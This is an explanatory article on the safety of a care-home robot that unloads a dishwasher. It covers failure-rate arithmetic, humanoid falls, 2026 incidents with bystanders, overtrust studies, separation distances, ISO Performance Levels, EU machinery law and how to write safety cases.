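For the dropped knife, severity depends on the knife and on what it hits. Exposure is the share of the time that somebody is close enough for a falling knife to reach them. The same drop is harmless in an empty kitchen at night and dangerous just after lunch. The dangerous event is the drop. A carer who sees the knife slip may step back in time, but a resident in a wheelchair probably can't. A better gripper would make drops rarer, but it wouldn't change the severity, the exposure or a person's chance of getting out of the way.

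### From one kitchen to 10,000

At a success rate of 99.9%, the robot fails with about 29 of the 29,200 items it handles each year. Assume that 1% of those failures endanger someone. For example, a person might be close enough in 5% of cases and unable to get out of the way in a fifth of those. The expected number of dangerous events is

29,200 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.29 a year

One care home would have an event about every three and a half years on average, so its manager could easily see none in the first two years and conclude that the robot was safe. Ten thousand such robots would have about 2,900 events a year. If one in ten events injured somebody, that would be about 290 injuries a year, or one for every million items.

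Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold, but some factors could be further off than others. After a year with 29 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 99.86% to 99.93%. Even if none of those failures endangered anyone, the share of failures that are dangerous could still be anything up to nearly 10%.

| Assumption changed | Dangerous events a year, 10,000 robots |
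|---|---|
| None | 2,900 |
| Success rate is 99.93% | 2,000 |
| Success rate is 99.86% | 4,100 |
| 0.1% of failures endanger someone | 290 |
| 10% of failures endanger someone | 29,000 |

The assumed share of failures that endanger someone, 1%, therefore matters far more than the success rate, and it is the number that suppliers are least likely to have measured. It also becomes harder to measure as robots improve, because they fail less often. Confirming that it is below 1% takes about 300 failures, none of which endangers anyone, and a robot that fails 29 times a year would take about ten years to reach that many.

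The estimate could also be too low because a person reaching into the rack changes the scene, and robots fail more often when the scene changes. If somebody is close enough during 5% of picks, and the robot is ten times as likely to fail then, just over a third of all failures would happen with a person close by, instead of 5%. If a fifth of those people can't get out of the way, about 7% of failures would endanger someone, and the estimate for 10,000 robots would rise to about 20,000 events a year.

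The calculation also leaves out harm from successful picks. There are 999 of these for every failure, so even a tiny risk in each one adds up. If the arm endangers someone in one successful pick in 100,000, that adds 0.29 events a year and doubles the total to 0.58. Raising the success rate to 99.99% would then reduce the total only to 0.32, because better grasping doesn't protect people in the arm's path.

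### When switching the robot off is dangerous

Stopping is usually the safest thing a fixed arm can do, but a two-legged robot has to keep its motors running to stay upright. If somebody presses the emergency stop, or the battery fails, "it can fall over and crush you", as safety engineer Michele Silva put it in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. In a care home, this might happen while a resident is leaning on the robot for support.

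Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot, partly because of its weight and partly because of how it keeps its balance. When a humanoid starts to tip, its motors put a lot of energy into its legs. If it recovers, it gets rid of that energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it falls anyway, its legs may be swinging fast through the air, and a metal leg can hit anyone nearby, as can the falling body.

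Brooks argues that the many people who have felt safe standing next to half-size humanoids have learned little about the safety of full-size ones. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its volume by eight, and its mass too if the materials stay the same. By his reckoning, moving the robot in the same way then takes eight times as much energy. He adds that the real figure could be higher, because a leg's strength grows only with its cross-section, so a larger robot may need disproportionately thick legs.

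For a fall, eight is too low even without thicker legs. The energy released is

E = mgh

where m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is how far the robot's centre of mass drops. Doubling the robot's size makes m eight times as large and h twice as large, so E grows sixteenfold. For an 80 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 80 cm, E is about 630 joules, as much as a 10 kg sack of rice dropped from over six metres. A half-size copy would weigh 10 kg, drop 40 cm and release about 39 joules. Not all of this energy would go into a person underneath, but the full-size robot has far more of it to deliver.

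Eighty kilograms is a realistic weight. Neura Robotics' two-legged 4NE1 weighs about that much, and Mint reports that some humanoids are approaching 200 pounds (91 kg). Neura's founder says that if 4NE1 detects a fault and can't recover its balance, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility Robotics' newest humanoid dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass before anything has gone wrong, but the robot must first detect the person, and its motors must be working.

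Other companies avoid the problem by leaving out the legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its robots into a wheeled base, and a co-founder says they won't fall. The care home's robot also has wheels, which is a considerable advantage if someone has to stop it in a hurry. (An expert panel at ISO expects to publish a standard on humanoids' loss of balance by mid-2028.)

### Mishaps with bystanders in 2026

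In mid-2026, humanoid makers said they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by their robots. That is good news, but many of the robots have had little contact with people. Agility's, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. As with driverless cars, calculating an injury rate requires knowing how long the machines have spent near people.

Several robots that got close to people in 2026 hit them or their belongings. At a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, a dancing humanoid knocked plates and chopsticks off a table. An employee said somebody had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance, according to a Mercury News report cited in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026). The restaurant chain told NBC News, in a statement quoted by ThePrint, that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and that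 staff had moved it closer to the table at a guest's request. The two accounts are compatible, and in both the robot may have correctly performed a programmed dance in too small a space.

Three waiters had to drag the robot away by a strap at its neck while it kept dancing, according to HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*. An NBC technology analyst said that the robot ought to have an emergency stop, but that the staff in the video didn't seem to know how to use it.

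On 21 March, a humanoid performing in China's Shaanxi province hit a boy in the face with its outstretched arm. NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) reports that the show took place inside a cordon, but this evidently didn't keep the boy out of the arm's reach. The article also says the robot continued its routine even as handlers pulled it away. The robot was believed to be a Unitree G1, which weighs about 35 kg.

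The same article mentions that a Unitree robot in Macau frightened an elderly woman so badly that she needed hospital treatment. Care homes should take this incident seriously, because many of their residents are frail and may not expect to meet a robot in the corridor.

On 1 June, another humanoid, probably also a G1, kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial arts show in Xinjiang. The AI Incident Database's *Robotics* page records that the robot was performing near children without clear barriers and that nobody has established why it kicked him. His mother said he was not seriously hurt. His parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). Some commentators called for buffer zones at such shows.

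NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) describes a robot that fell at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May and kept kicking while the performers around it backed away. This is close to what Brooks warns about, a robot whose legs are still moving as it falls or lies on the floor. In October, Unitree's new H2-X fell during a side flip and part of its leg came off, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026).

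Most of these reports began with a video that spread online, so they are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. None of the robots was picking anything up. But the blow in Shaanxi and the broken routine in Cupertino look like harm from robots that were doing their task, and both robots might have scored fairly well on their dancing.

### Why people stand too close

The guest in Cupertino wanted the robot nearer to the table. People's choices, which depend on what they think a robot can do, affect how often they are exposed to it and how ready they are to get out of its way.

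The best-known experiment on this is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech. A robot guided each volunteer to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove round in circles. Then the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although they could have left by the marked door they had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it navigate badly.

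The researchers had expected the robot's mistakes to make people less willing to follow it. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most volunteers still didn't leave the way they had come in.

The experiment was small, and it tested whether people would follow a robot's directions, not whether they would stand within reach of its arm. The volunteers may also have trusted the university not to put them in real danger. But the experiment shows that seeing a robot fail isn't always enough to make people cautious.

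A more recent study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), found the same tendency in a different task. Colin Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers decide whether people in briefly shown images were enemies or civilians, then gave them a robot's opinion. The opinions were random, but when the robot disagreed with the volunteers, they changed their minds in most cases and became much less accurate. Those who thought the robot more intelligent trusted it more. Again, the robot put nobody at physical risk. Such studies are a small part of the field. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while social and ethical questions such as users' trust received less attention.

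In the care home, overtrust is likely to grow as the robot improves. At 99.9% success, a carer who watched every pick would see about 1,000 items handled correctly between failures, over twelve or thirteen days. Few people would stay alert for that long, and a carer might look at a phone instead, as the operator in Tempe did.

Suppose the supplier improves the robot's success rate from 99% to 99.9%, so that it fails a tenth as often. If people stayed as far away as before, dangerous events from failures would drop from 2.9 to 0.29 a year. But suppose staff and residents, having seen how well the robot works, spend three times as long within its reach. Failures would then cause about 0.9 dangerous events a year, and successful picks would also cause about 0.9, up from 0.29. The total would fall from 3.2 events a year to 1.8, a drop of only about 45%, even though the robot fails 90% less often.

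## Protective measures that do not rely on the robot's skill

If the arm always stopped before it could hit anyone, it would matter much less how often the robot fails or how close people stand to it. Engineers have designed dangerous machines this way for decades, with one part that does the work and a separate, much simpler part that prevents harm.

In the care home, the learned policy would choose each movement, and a safety controller would block any movement that broke its rules. The controller is a small computer with its own sensors and way of cutting power to the motors. It only has to detect, for example, that something has come within a metre of the arm, not recognise that it is a glass. Its program is short enough for an engineer to check every case, which nobody can do for a policy with billions of parameters. The supplier can also retrain the policy every month without repeating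 all the safety tests, as long as the policy can't overrule the controller or change how fast the arm moves and stops.

Under ISO 12100, a designer should try to remove a hazard before guarding against it, and should rely on warnings only for what remains. The care home could buy plastic tumblers, which don't shatter when dropped, and have staff unload the knives. Both measures would reduce the risk without making the robot better at grasping.

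### Keeping people away from the arm

The simplest protection is to keep people out of the robot's work zone, as Amazon does with its warehouse arm, Vulcan. If the software sends the arm the wrong way, the arm may hit a storage pod, but nobody is standing there. A software update does not weaken this protection.

A fence doesn't protect someone who has to go inside it. The worker who died in Western Australia had entered a fenced area while the robot still had power. An interlock is a switch that prevents this by cutting the power when the gate opens. The robot should restart only after someone presses a reset button outside the fence, from a spot where they can see that nobody is still inside.

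The care home could fit an interlock to the kitchen door. At 30 seconds an item, a load takes 20 minutes, so two loads a day would close the kitchen to everyone else for 40 minutes. An interlock may be the manager's cheapest protection, but it's no use if residents have to walk through the kitchen to reach the garden.

Barriers are a bigger nuisance in a warehouse. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, complains in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a customer can't install 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure.

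### Limiting force and speed

If people have to share the robot's space, a designer can try to make contact harmless. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set limits on how hard a robot may press on each part of the body, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated this approach. The 2016 limits for a steady squeeze are 140 newtons on the chest or hand and 65 on the face. A brief knock may reach twice that force on the chest or hand, but the specification allows no increase for the face.

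To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body part as a spring. Let k be its stiffness, F the force limit and v the speed of the collision. The spring has to absorb the energy of the impact before the force exceeds F, which gives

v = F/√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂

Here m₁ is the effective mass of the body part and m₂ that of the arm and its load. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the arm and its load have an effective mass of 11 kg, μ is about 8.6 kg, and a brief knock of 280 newtons corresponds to a speed of 0.6 metres per second.

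The pressure limits that accompany these force limits came from tests of when healthy adults begin to feel pain, but care home residents may bruise or break bones much more easily. If a frail resident can tolerate only half the force, the permitted speed also halves, to 0.3 metres per second.

### Stopping at a safe distance

The arm can move faster if it stops before anyone reaches it. The required distance is

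S = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + d + C

The person walks towards the robot at speed vₕ for the time the robot takes to react (tᵣ) and stop (tₛ). The robot keeps moving at speed vᵣ until it reacts, then travels another distance d while braking. C is an allowance for measurement errors and for parts of the body that the sensor doesn't detect.

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, a common assumption in machine safety. The arm moves towards them at 0.5 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.64 m. The arm covers 0.05 m before it reacts and 0.075 m while braking at a constant rate. With an allowance of 0.2 m, the separation distance S is about 0.97 m, measured from the nearest point of the arm.

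Half a second of extra delay in perception adds (1.6 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 1.05 m:

| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.97 m |
| Powered wheelchair at 1.8 m/s | 1.05 m |
| Allowance of 0.85 m for an outstretched arm | 1.62 m |
| Half a second of extra perception delay | 2.02 m |

The row with the larger allowance matters when a scanner near the floor detects only people's legs, because a resident's hand may be most of a metre ahead of their feet.

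The delay more than doubles the distance, so the floor area in which a person's presence stops the robot more than quadruples. In a small kitchen, the robot might hardly ever move. A slow but accurate vision model can therefore be a worse choice for this job than a fast sensor that can't tell a resident from a trolley.

### Performance Levels

None of this protects anyone if the stop circuit is broken. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades each safety function by how often it fails dangerously, for instance by leaving the motors on when it should cut the power. Its five Performance Levels (PL) correspond to these rates:

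| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures, running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| PL b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| PL c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| PL d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

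By the rule of three, a supplier would need three million failure-free hours to demonstrate PL d by testing alone. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the components' failure records, how the components are connected, and the share of its own faults that the system detects. They also have to follow strict procedures when writing the software, because bugs, unlike relay failures, don't come from wear.

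For example, suppose a stop circuit has two channels, either of which can cut the power. Each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the robot tests both every 24 hours. The rate at which both fail independently between tests is roughly

(1/100,000)² × 24 = 2.4 in a billion per hour

That would be better than PL e requires. But water in the control cabinet could disable both channels at once. If 2% of failures have a shared cause like this, the rate of joint failure is 0.02/100,000, or 2 in 10 million per hour. That is about 80 times the rate for independent failures and only good enough for PL d. Shared causes account for most joint failures here for the same reason that one blanket could account for most of a camera's dangerous misses.

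A designer chooses the level by considering how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid harm, as with the dropped knife. An arm that could seriously injure residents who are often nearby and can't move quickly needs PL e. If people could usually step aside, PL d would be enough. Brandt writes in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that humanoids may also need PL e in some settings. He has a commercial interest in the comparison because he is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which makes industrial arms, but the standard supports this claim.

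A Performance Level covers faults in the safety system, not how often a working camera misses somebody. If the kitchen robot is on for two hours a day, a PL d stop function should have at most 0.0007 dangerous failures a year. If people approach the arm 20 times a day and a camera misses 1% of those approaches, it misses 73 a year, about 100,000 times that limit. When a supplier advertises a person detector running on a "PL d" computer, the rating covers the computer, and the supplier still needs evidence of how often the detector misses people.

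### Monitors that warn of a failed pick

Other monitors, such as Agia's Sentinel, check the learned policy itself. Many policies plan in action chunks, and each new chunk overlaps the previous one, so the policy plans the same moment twice. Sentinel raises an alarm if the two plans differ sharply, because the policy is then behaving erratically. A policy can also be consistent but stuck, for example if it keeps pushing a plate against the edge of the rack. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing.

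Agia's monitors need no recordings of failures, which are rare and expensive to collect. The supplier can set the alarm threshold from successful picks alone. Suppose it records the largest disagreement in each of 99 successful picks and sets the threshold at the highest of these values. If the next successful pick is made under the same conditions, the chance that it triggers a false alarm is 1 in 100. At 80 picks a day, that means a little under one false alarm a day.

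This calculation includes no failures, so it does not measure how many the monitor catches. New crockery would also change the false alarm rate. The consistency check may miss the error when a policy reaches smoothly and consistently for a resident's hand. The vision-language model might detect it, but such models have proved unreliable at judging whether robots have failed.

The warning also has to come early enough. A glass dropped from worktop height reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so an alarm after the glass slips won't save it. Like Ahmed and colleagues' recovery controller, this kind of monitor can make the robot more reliable, but the stop function still has to work when the monitor misses something.

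### When safety depends on skill after all

A laser scanner stops the arm for a resident, but also for a trolley, a chair or an open dishwasher door. In a busy room, staff would soon ask for a more selective system. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says that a humanoid approaching her in an aisle must first recognise that she is a human, "not a stone pillar". That usually requires learned recognition, so the safety function would then have all the earlier problems with crouching carers and covered wheelchairs.

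A designer can reduce the danger by teaching the system to recognise harmless objects, such as pillars, instead of people. If the system treats everything else as a person, most of its mistakes will only cause delays. It can still mistake a person for a pillar, but it no longer needs to have learned what every kind of person looks like.

Limits on the arm's force don't make a knife safe. A blade pressed against a hand with only ten newtons of force over one square millimetre exerts a pressure of 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, more than three times what ISO/TS 15066 allows on a hand. Even a stationary arm can injure somebody who walks into the blade. The designer also has to decide what the gripper does when the power goes off. A gripper held closed by a spring doesn't drop the knife, but it also doesn't release a resident's fingers if they are caught in it.

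eWeek's *Nvidia's New 'Halos' System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* points out that humanoids have to hand things to colleagues, so they can't simply avoid touching people. Care work involves much more contact. A robot that lifts a 60 kg resident out of bed has to support about 590 newtons, over four times the limit for a steady squeeze on the chest. It can do this gently if it spreads the load over a large enough area, but then the resident's safety depends on how well the robot places its arms. A separate controller can still limit the speed and the total force, but it can't easily detect whether the robot is supporting the resident's back or pulling on a shoulder.

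A balancing robot may fall if somebody cuts the power, so its stop function has to include some of the skill needed to stay upright.

### Agility's robot that kneels

An early version of Digit, Agility Robotics' two-legged warehouse robot, had only a remote emergency stop, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new danger because the robot fell over if it lost contact with the controller. They later put a safety controller inside the robot, where it can step in if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision.

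Agility also gave Digit a Category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest, whereas a Category 0 stop cuts power immediately. This lets Digit stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the robot's safety controller provides functions at PL d. Even so, Agility kept every Digit it had deployed behind barriers.

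Agility Robotics' Digit 5, presented in September 2026, is supposed to work without a safety cage. It uses cameras and other sensors to look for people, and it can go around them, stop or sit down. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that a separate safety controller triggers these responses when somebody gets too close, and that the robot weighs 129 kg. If its centre of mass dropped 80 cm in a fall, it would release about 1,000 joules, so it makes sense for the robot to sit down before it can fall.

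But sitting down takes time. Suppose Digit moves, reacts and stops like the arm in the earlier example, then needs another two seconds to sit. The total is 2.4 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 3.8 m. Adding the robot's own travel and the same allowance brings the distance to about 4.2 m. Digit has to detect the person from that far away, which is hard if they come round a corner.

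Agility's chief technology officer, quoted by Tangermann, says the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. This could prevent many unnecessary stops, but a wrong classification could produce the wrong response, as it did in Tempe. A safer arrangement would use the classification only to choose a more cautious response than the default.

Agility's chief executive told McKinsey that the company had solved the problem of working safely near people. Some customers should be able to judge that claim from the first half of 2027, when Agility plans to give them early access. Earlier Digits have logged over 65,000 hours, but behind barriers, so those hours are poor evidence of how well Digit 5 detects people. They are also too few to support a claim to PL d. Even with no dangerous failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be one in about 22,000 hours, which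 is only PL a. Any claim to PL d therefore has to rest mainly on engineering analysis.

Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines. Agility plans to deploy its robots first among trained industrial workers, and expects robots that deal with the public to need far more advanced safety technology and more evidence. A care home should not treat a robot's approval for warehouse work as approval to use it around residents.

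### NVIDIA's Halos

Digit 5 uses a computer from NVIDIA's Halos, a set of safety hardware and software for robots. According to NVIDIA, the computer has a "safety island" that is physically isolated from the processors running the AI models and has its own power, clock and connections. If the main software freezes, the island can still trigger a stop, but it can't correct a camera model that fails to detect someone in the room.

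Halos also includes a design in which cameras around the building supplement the robot's own sensors. NVIDIA's main example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's sensors wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When the building's cameras show that the forklift is in the trailer and the loading area is empty, the system switches off, or mutes, the forklift's own safety sensors. It switches them back on when a worker enters the area. A monitor also restores them if a light fails, steam obscures a camera, or the images no longer resemble the training data. TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company, has inspected the concept.

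NVIDIA concludes that "safety and productivity are no longer in tension". That depends on how often the system mutes the sensors. Suppose the forklift's sensors miss one person in 1,000, the cameras miss one in 100, and they miss people independently. With both active, only one person in 100,000 escapes detection. With the forklift's sensors muted, one in 100 does. If the sensors are off for a tenth of the time, and people are just as likely to walk in then, the average is

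0.1 × 1/100 + 0.9 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1/1,000

That is about what the forklift's sensors would achieve without cameras. The system has used the cameras' entire benefit to make the forklift faster. Muting may still be reasonable if people rarely enter the loading area, but somebody has to show that.

The software forwards an event only if its confidence is high, which reduces false alarms but could delay or suppress a report that somebody has entered the area. It also discards reports that arrive too late. An integrator has to make sure that the forklift slows down or stops when a report is missing, and that the system doesn't assume the area is empty.

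The care home could use outside cameras more cautiously. A camera in the corridor could slow the arm before a resident reaches the kitchen door, while the robot's own sensors stayed on. If the camera missed someone, they would be no worse protected than without it.

### Standards for robots near people

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Three matter most here, and none fits a care robot perfectly:

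| Standard | What it covers | Difficulty for the care home |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and the workplaces around them, including contact limits | Assumes an industrial setting, not a home for frail people |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, in the 2014 edition; ISO has been working on a broader revision for service robots | Closest to the care home's use, but does not settle how to validate a learned policy |
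| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must keep balancing | Unfinished, and not meant for care |

ZDNet Korea reports that ISO approved work on ISO 25785-1 in May 2025 and aims to publish it around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. They found it hard to agree on what counts as a humanoid, so they chose to cover any industrial mobile robot that may fall when it loses power. The standard would not cover the care home's wheeled robot if it stays upright with the power off. It would cover Digit 5, but Agility plans to make that robot generally available by the end of 2027, some months before the standard is due.

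### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law is changing sooner. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, a correction moved the regulation's start date from 14 to 20 January 2027.

The European Parliament's new *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess certain products before sale, including safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. It treats machines with such a safety system built in similarly. A learned person detector that stops the arm may well fall into this category, but a learned policy that only unloads crockery doesn't do so just because it learns. Suppliers therefore have a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep the stopping function separate from the unloading policy and to use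 a simple sensor for stopping if it is good enough.

"Self-evolving" is an awkward term because a supplier could train a detector once, freeze it, and argue that its behaviour no longer evolves. That argument would be harder to make for a detector that keeps learning in the care home.

According to CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, manufacturers of self-evolving machines have two further duties. The risk assessment must cover how the machine will behave after it goes on sale, and the machine must store data each time its safety software makes a decision. These records could help an investigator find out whether the robot detected a resident before it hit her.

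The EU amended these rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves machinery to a different section of an annex to the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, explains that the AI Act's technical obligations therefore no longer apply directly to machinery, and that AI in machines falls mainly under the machinery rules. The aim was to avoid overlapping requirements. A UK Government memorandum on the amendment says that the existing routes for assessing machines remain, so the change did not abolish outside assessment of learned safety functions.

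Detailed standards for applying the new rules to AI are still missing. In May, before the amendment passed, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to take account of the latest science and technology.

The date that matters to a buyer also depends on where the care home is. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper, the EU regulation applies in Northern Ireland from 20 January 2027 under the Windsor Framework, the agreement that keeps some EU rules in force there. Great Britain has its own machinery regulations, so a supplier may have to follow a different procedure for a home in Leeds than for one in Belfast.

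## Writing the safety case for a task that only looks easy

Machinery standards and laws cover the robot's stop function in some detail, but they don't settle how to argue that a learned policy is safe enough in a particular kitchen. The supplier has to make that argument in the safety case, with help from the manager, who knows the crockery, the staff and the residents. Both may leave things out because unloading a dishwasher seems simple.

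### From the whole kitchen to one detector

The University of York publishes two sets of guidance that fit together. SACE covers a whole autonomous system in its surroundings, and AMLAS covers a single component that uses machine learning, such as a detector that finds people's hands. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work on the whole system into eight stages:

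1. Define what the robot does by itself, its operating conditions, and the scenarios it will meet within them.
2. Identify the scenarios that could end in harm.
3. Specify how the robot must behave to make those scenarios acceptably safe.
4. Turn this into safety requirements for each part of the robot.
5. Check that the design can meet them.
6. Look for new dangers that the design itself creates.
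7. Decide what happens when the robot leaves its operating conditions.
8. Test the robot against the requirements, or prove mathematically that it meets them.

The team often has to return from a later stage to an earlier one. At each stage, the team also writes the part of the safety case that explains why that stage's work is good enough.

To find dangerous scenarios, the team breaks a task into steps and picks out the points where the robot makes a decision. It then compares the real situation with what the robot has detected, and works through each option. If the decision is whether to close the gripper while somebody may be reaching into the rack, the analysis might look like this:

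| Hand in the rack? | Robot detects a hand? | Gripper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stays open | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Closes | Crushed fingers |
| Yes | No | Closes | Crushed fingers |
| No | Yes | Stays open | Delay, with the arm blocking the rack |
| No | No | Closes | Normal pick |

A perfect detector would not prevent all the injuries in this table, because the robot could detect the hand and close the gripper anyway. A learned policy might do that if nothing in its training connected hands with stopping.

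*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for assuring the detector itself, starting with deciding how much of the protection the learned component has to provide. If a separate device keeps the gripper's force harmless, the detector can be less reliable. The team then turns "never close on a hand" into a measurable requirement, which might be that the detector finds 99.9% of hands within 10 cm of the gripper, gloved or bare, in any light that the operating conditions allow. A general accuracy score is not enough, because it counts harmless and dangerous mistakes equally.

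The third stage concerns the data, which must match the place of use, cover its variety, be accurately labelled and be balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting kidney failure whose training patients were 93.6% male, although doctors would use it for women too. A hand detector trained mostly on young engineers' hands might have similar trouble in a care home.

The team trains the model in the fourth stage and verifies it in the fifth, using data the developers have never seen. Mathematical proofs can supplement these tests, but they may cover very little. An engineer who proves that a network's answer stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06 doesn't learn much about how well it works in rain, or in steam from a dishwasher. In the last stage, the team installs the detector in the robot, tests it again, and sets up the system to check that the assumptions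 behind the tests, such as good lighting, still hold.

AMLAS fits a hand detector better than it fits the policy that moves the arm. It focuses on supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. Behaviour cloning is also supervised learning, but there are many good ways to lift a glass, so the policy's requirements have to concern what happens to the glass and the people nearby. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to policies that learn by trial and error.

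AMLAS also assumes that the requirements it receives from the wider safety analysis are correct, and SACE assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". If the wider analysis left out hands in the rack, a team could follow AMLAS perfectly and still have no hand detector.

### Harm when nothing is broken

Traditional safety engineering concentrates on faults, such as a broken relay or a software bug. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers harm from a system that works as designed. Engineers look for ways in which people can be expected to misuse the system, and for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the design. The software's failure to predict the woman's path in Tempe is a good example of such a weakness.

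The standard sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting its use. They search for unknown ones through varied tests and trial operation until they have good reason to believe the remaining risk is acceptable. When a task looks easy, the unknown hazardous group may be larger than anyone expects because nobody has thought it worth searching.

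*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for the learned component that detects pedestrians in an emergency braking system. It uses the AMLAS method, which by the paper's count produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. That is a lot of work for one learned component, and a kitchen robot may have several.

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other products that work without human supervision, covers the whole safety case. It focuses on the quality of the safety argument, as Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains, and does not set a test for vehicles to pass. It contains long lists of topics, called prompts, for the writers of a safety case to consider. UL wrote the prompts in the first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), mainly for cars and vans but expected many of them to apply to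 other autonomous systems.

The prompts could remind the care home's supplier of hazards it would not have thought of by itself, but they aren't a complete list. They were written for vans, so they are unlikely to mention wine glasses. According to the scope of UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient, and design teams should add their own items.

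### Looking for reasons why the case is wrong

In 2020 the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of writing safety cases in which defeaters, or doubts about the case, are central. The writers have to search for doubts about their own case and keep a record of each one and what they did about it. They can answer a doubt with evidence or further argument, change the system or the claim, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why the remaining risk is small. They should stop only when they have good reason to think that no realistic new information would overturn the conclusion.

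For example, the claim that the arm stops before reaching anyone might rest on a laser scanner near the floor. A defeater would be that a resident can lean across the worktop, above the beam. Repeating the tests with people walking towards the robot wouldn't cover this case. The supplier would have to add a sensor at worktop height, block access from that side, or narrow the claim.

### A fragment for the dishwasher robot

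The fragment below separates what happens inside the operating conditions from what happens outside them, as SACE does, and records defeaters, as Assurance 2.0 does. No standard prescribes the fragment itself, and its claims, conditions and limits are invented for illustration.

The top claim is that the robot causes fewer than two injuries per million items while it unloads the dishwasher in this kitchen. One of the two is an allowance for contact with the robot, and the other is for things it drops or breaks. At 29,200 items a year, this would mean less than one injury in 17 years. The claim applies under these operating conditions:

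- The robot works only between this dishwasher and these shelves, from a marked position on the floor.
- It handles 11 listed types of plate, bowl, mug and tumbler, wet or dry. Staff take out knives and cracked items first.
- The ceiling lamps are on and the blinds are down.
- Staff, residents and visitors may enter, including children and people who use wheelchairs or walking frames.
- The robot runs named versions of its policy and its safety software.

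Five smaller claims support the top one:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The arm stops before it can hit or trap anyone | Performance Level calculation; stopping tests with people walking, crouching and using wheelchairs | Somebody leans over the worktop, above the scanner's beam |
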